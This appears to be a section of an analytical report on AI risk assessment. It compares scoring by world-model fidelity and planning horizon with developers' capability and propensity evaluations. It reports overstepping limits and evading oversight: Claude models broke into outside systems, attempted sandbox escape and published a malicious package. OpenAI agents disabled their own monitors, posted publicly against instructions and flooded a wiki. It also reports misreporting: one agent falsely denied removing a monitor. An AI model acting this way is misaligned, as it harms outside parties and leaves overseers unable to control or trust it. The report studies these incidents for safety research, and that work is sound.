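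Risk might instead depend on the two scores in a way that no weighted sum captures. In the argument about power-seeking, an agent needs both an accurate model of power and long-term aims to seek power, so the lower of the two scores may matter most. On a ten-point scale, a system that scores 9 for fidelity and 1 for planning horizon has the same average as one that scores 5 for both, but it may pose less risk because its lower score is 1 rather than 5.

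For ordinary systems, the average of the scores for world-model fidelity and planning horizon closely tracks the lower of the two. If the scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the average explains 89% of the variation in the lower score. With a correlation of 0.8, close to what many benchmarks show, it explains 96%. The average is misleading mainly for systems that score high on one dimension and low on the other. An evaluator who used it would rate a system like Scientist AI about the same as a moderately capable agent with long-term goals of its own.

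## Risk assessments and incidents in deployed systems

AI developers already assess risk with more than one score, but they mostly divide risk by type of harm, such as weapons or hacking, rather than by fidelity and planning horizon. In 2026 several developers had to explain why their agents had broken into other organisations' computers or weakened their own monitoring. Their investigations provide some evidence on whether such incidents come from wrong predictions, long-term aims or something else.

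### What assessors measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), by a team led by Google DeepMind, lists nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test. Long-horizon planning and situational awareness are separate entries. The other seven are cyber-offense, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation.

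Their entry on long-horizon planning covers a model's ability to make plans with many interdependent steps, adapt them to surprises, and do this in new settings without much trial and error. This ability is closer to search depth and task length than to how far into the future the model gives weight to consequences. The latter comes up in a separate list of behaviours for alignment evaluations, which includes pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied.

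World-model fidelity had no entry of its own, but several entries besides situational awareness depend on it. Deception includes predicting how a lie will affect a person. The example for political strategy is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs, which the best systems of 2026 may well achieve.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. They expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, but left open which combinations matter most. They noted that a user or another AI system can supply a missing capability, such as planning. They left out harm from models that do important work incompetently, although low fidelity is most dangerous in those cases.

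Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; and loss of control. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* also set up research categories for capabilities that might lead to severe harm but didn't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

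These areas depend on fidelity and horizon to different degrees. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon already measures its fidelity in the relevant chemistry or biology, so a general fidelity score would probably add little. Loss of control depends on both properties and on how well the model understands its own situation, so measuring fidelity and horizon separately could be more useful there.

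Developers also test what models tend to do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits how far such results generalise. Situational awareness therefore needs to be measured as a capability and taken into account when interpreting other measurements.

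### Two proposals from October 2026

To show which part of an agent's work went wrong, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose giving it five scores from 0 to 1:

- **Context sensitivity** is how well it responds to relevant changes in its instructions or circumstances and ignores irrelevant ones.
- **Temporal continuity** is how consistently it remembers and updates what it knows.
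- **Multimodal coordination** is how well it combines several tools or kinds of information.
- **Adaptive interaction** is how well it changes its strategy after a failure.
- **Metacognitive monitoring** is how well it notices its own errors and gaps in knowledge, and acts on them.

To measure each capability, an evaluator changes one thing about a task and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change. The evaluator might test temporal continuity by inserting a fact that contradicts a later one, or metacognitive monitoring by making the task unsolvable.

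Upreti and colleagues also divide an agent's world model into seven parts, including models of its tools, of other agents, of what the user really wants, and of itself. They expect that agents with equal success rates can have different profiles across these parts, and that these differences will predict different failures in real use. They haven't yet tested this claim of incremental validity, and the profiles they give for common types of agent are illustrative guesses.

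They also expect agents with explicit, well-maintained world models to score higher on all five criteria. If they are right, the five scores may rise together, and a single score could summarize much of the profile. None of the criteria measures how much weight an agent gives to distant consequences.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argue that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. They follow an error through six stages: observations, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. It predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. The robot might pass a test of how objects move, because its mistake was about where the obstacle was.

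A world model can also contain everything needed to predict rewards but lack a fact needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one. Wang and colleagues would therefore look for evidence at each stage and check whether changing the model's predictions changes what the whole system does. Anthropic ran roughly this kind of experiment on its own incidents.

### Claude models that broke into real systems

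In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed.

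Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

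The evidence of bias comes from comparing a model with copies of itself. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs the model had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions during the incident. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the figures were 66% and 31%. Mythos 5 would have scored well at recognising real systems on a fidelity test of short, separate questions, but it made little use of this ability during a long task.

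An honest mistake could explain some of this, because many of the environments Anthropic trains its models in are simulated. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet. It should raise the probability that the internet is real to 17%. Three independent signs this strong should raise it to about 99%. But the signs aren't independent if the model suspects that it is in a complete replica of the internet, since a good replica would produce all of them. The internal research model concluded that it was in such a replica.

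Anthropic tested whether the models' beliefs drove their actions by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from there. The percentages below can be compared only within each model, because Anthropic counted different actions for each.

| Model | Change to the record | How often the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | none | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | added signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
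| Mythos 5 | plain statement that the internet was real | 0% by the same route |
| Internal research model | none | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | real company replaced with a fictitious one | 100% |
| Internal research model | its own reasoning began by stating that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | none | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | evidence that the target was a real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
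| Opus 4.7 | operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The added signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they hardly changed what it did. Poor fidelity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The plain statement did stop it, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company. It wrongly treated its actions as authorized, and it mostly held back when it learned that they weren't.

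A weakness of these replays is that each began partway through an attack, so a model may have continued partly because the record showed it already attacking.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, but this doesn't show that the models had long planning horizons. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 seemed strongly influenced by whatever it had read or done most recently. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder.

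Some of the persistence came from the harness. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. In another experiment, Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to give up without penalty. The model accepted every time, within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline.

### Instructions read as permission

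In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents disabled their own monitoring during routine programming. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages during a search and took this as a reason to suppress security alerts. Another removed a monitor so that its program would match an example, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring.

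Both cases resemble the Opus 4.7 incident, since the agents seem to have misjudged what people had authorised. In Upreti and colleagues' terms, the error would be in the agent's model of the task, which covers the difference between what a user literally asks for and what they want. Unlike the Claude models, these agents didn't face an impossible exercise, and nothing suggests that they thought the work was simulated.

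Propensity is the rival explanation for the agents' behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two possibilities, that the agents followed instructions too zealously or that they tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI has suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to compare matched pairs of tests, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activations. A useful pair might give an agent the same ambiguous instruction twice, once where following it too literally would remove a safety monitor and once where it would remove an unimportant display. An agent that removes both equally often is probably misreading instructions. If it removes the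 monitor more often, it may tend to avoid oversight.

The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading. The agent had handed the work to a second agent and might have lost track of what was done, or it might have been hiding the change. An agent that met Carlsmith's conditions and had long-term goals of its own would have a reason to remove a monitor and lie about it. But Zorz notes that neither agent was attacking anything, and one removed monitor is weak evidence that an agent has such goals.

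### More chances to cause harm in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an effect of persistence that the company had seen earlier in the year. During limited internal use, a model trained to work for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught, and the company paused access to it. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but after about an hour of work it also posted them on a public website.

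A longer run can lead to more harm even if the model's tendencies stay the same. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of crossing a boundary each time it meets an obstacle. It has about a 5% chance of crossing at least one boundary if it meets 5 obstacles, and about an 87% chance if it meets 200. An agent with a longer time horizon, in METR's sense, will tend to get longer assignments, so it could cause more incidents without any change in its aims.

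OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training a model to remember instructions better helped it stay aligned for longer. This fits the fading effect of the reminder in Anthropic's experiment and suggests that some of the harm comes from unreliable execution. OpenAI concluded that test runs should be about as long as runs in real use.

### Rates of harmful behaviour across models

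Anthropic then tested eight Claude models on simulated versions of the incidents. In a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution, it counted severely harmful actions such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In programming and data tasks, it counted attempts to leave the test environment without permission.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
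|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in its comparison, but it had the third-highest rate of harmful behaviour in the hacking exercise and the lowest in the other test. The previous version, Mythos 5, had far higher rates in both, so harmful behaviour did not simply rise with capability in these tests.

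The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, though with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. Within this group, a model's rate of harm in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in the other. Anyone reporting a risk score would therefore have to specify which harm it predicts, and a predictor that works for one may not work for the other.

Anthropic didn't score these models for fidelity or planning horizon, so its results can't show whether either would predict harm better than a capability score. The closest measure is a biased-reasoning score from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. It partly reflects how accurately a model interprets its situation, but it also covers excuses for breaking rules. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all had higher average scores than Mythos 5, which averaged about 4, but each took severely harmful actions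 less than half as often. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored below 2 and rarely or never tried to leave the test environment. In this small group, the score seems more closely related to attempts to leave than to severe harm in the hacking exercise.

In every simulated run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. That conclusion was correct in the simulations, though it was false in the original incidents. A model with high enough fidelity to recognise simulations could therefore look worse in this test than one that believes everything is real, even if it would behave well on the real internet. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

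Changing a model's training gives better evidence of its propensity. Anthropic simulated an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face, and made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. None of the eight models attacked. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, attacked in 38% of runs. Since the ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the result.

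In a second comparison, Anthropic started from a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more training on when to respect limits and accept failure. The resulting model's average biased-reasoning score was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Neither experiment changed how far into the future consequences counted, so they show that propensities matter in general but not whether planning horizon does.

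### Why incident counts are weak evidence

The number of known incidents depends on how hard developers look and what they choose to publish. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of records that the search had missed, then scanned a broader selection of about 481 million records and found no others as serious. One of its monitors would have caught the other incidents but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned the company most, so a count of detected incidents can leave out the worst ones.

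Companies may also find out about an incident without reporting it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged the episode and promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers the first reports under the new rules.

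A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had classed two further incidents as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a rise that autumn even if the agents had behaved no worse than before, and a company that disclosed nothing would look the safest on it.

Unequal use can also reverse a comparison of incident counts. Suppose one model causes 10 incidents in 10 million tasks and another causes 2 in 200,000. The first has five times as many incidents, but the second causes them at ten times the rate. Comparing rates also requires similar tasks, because a model that writes poems has fewer opportunities to break into a server than one that does security work. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol avoids this problem by using the same set of tasks for both, but it relies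 on a simulation.

Catalogues of incidents also reflect what their compilers decided to include. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception, and finds elements of both in 25. Both scores describe what agents did, not the abilities or aims behind it. The catalogue covers only agents that acted clearly against their users' intentions, so it can't show how often agents with good intentions and poor world models cause accidents.

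The number of independent cases is even smaller. Anthropic's four incidents all came from exercises by one partner, with the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and one of the incidents consists of four runs that attacked the same company. Even if the four incidents were independent, a count of four would be consistent with a long-run average of about one to ten incidents over a similar amount of testing.
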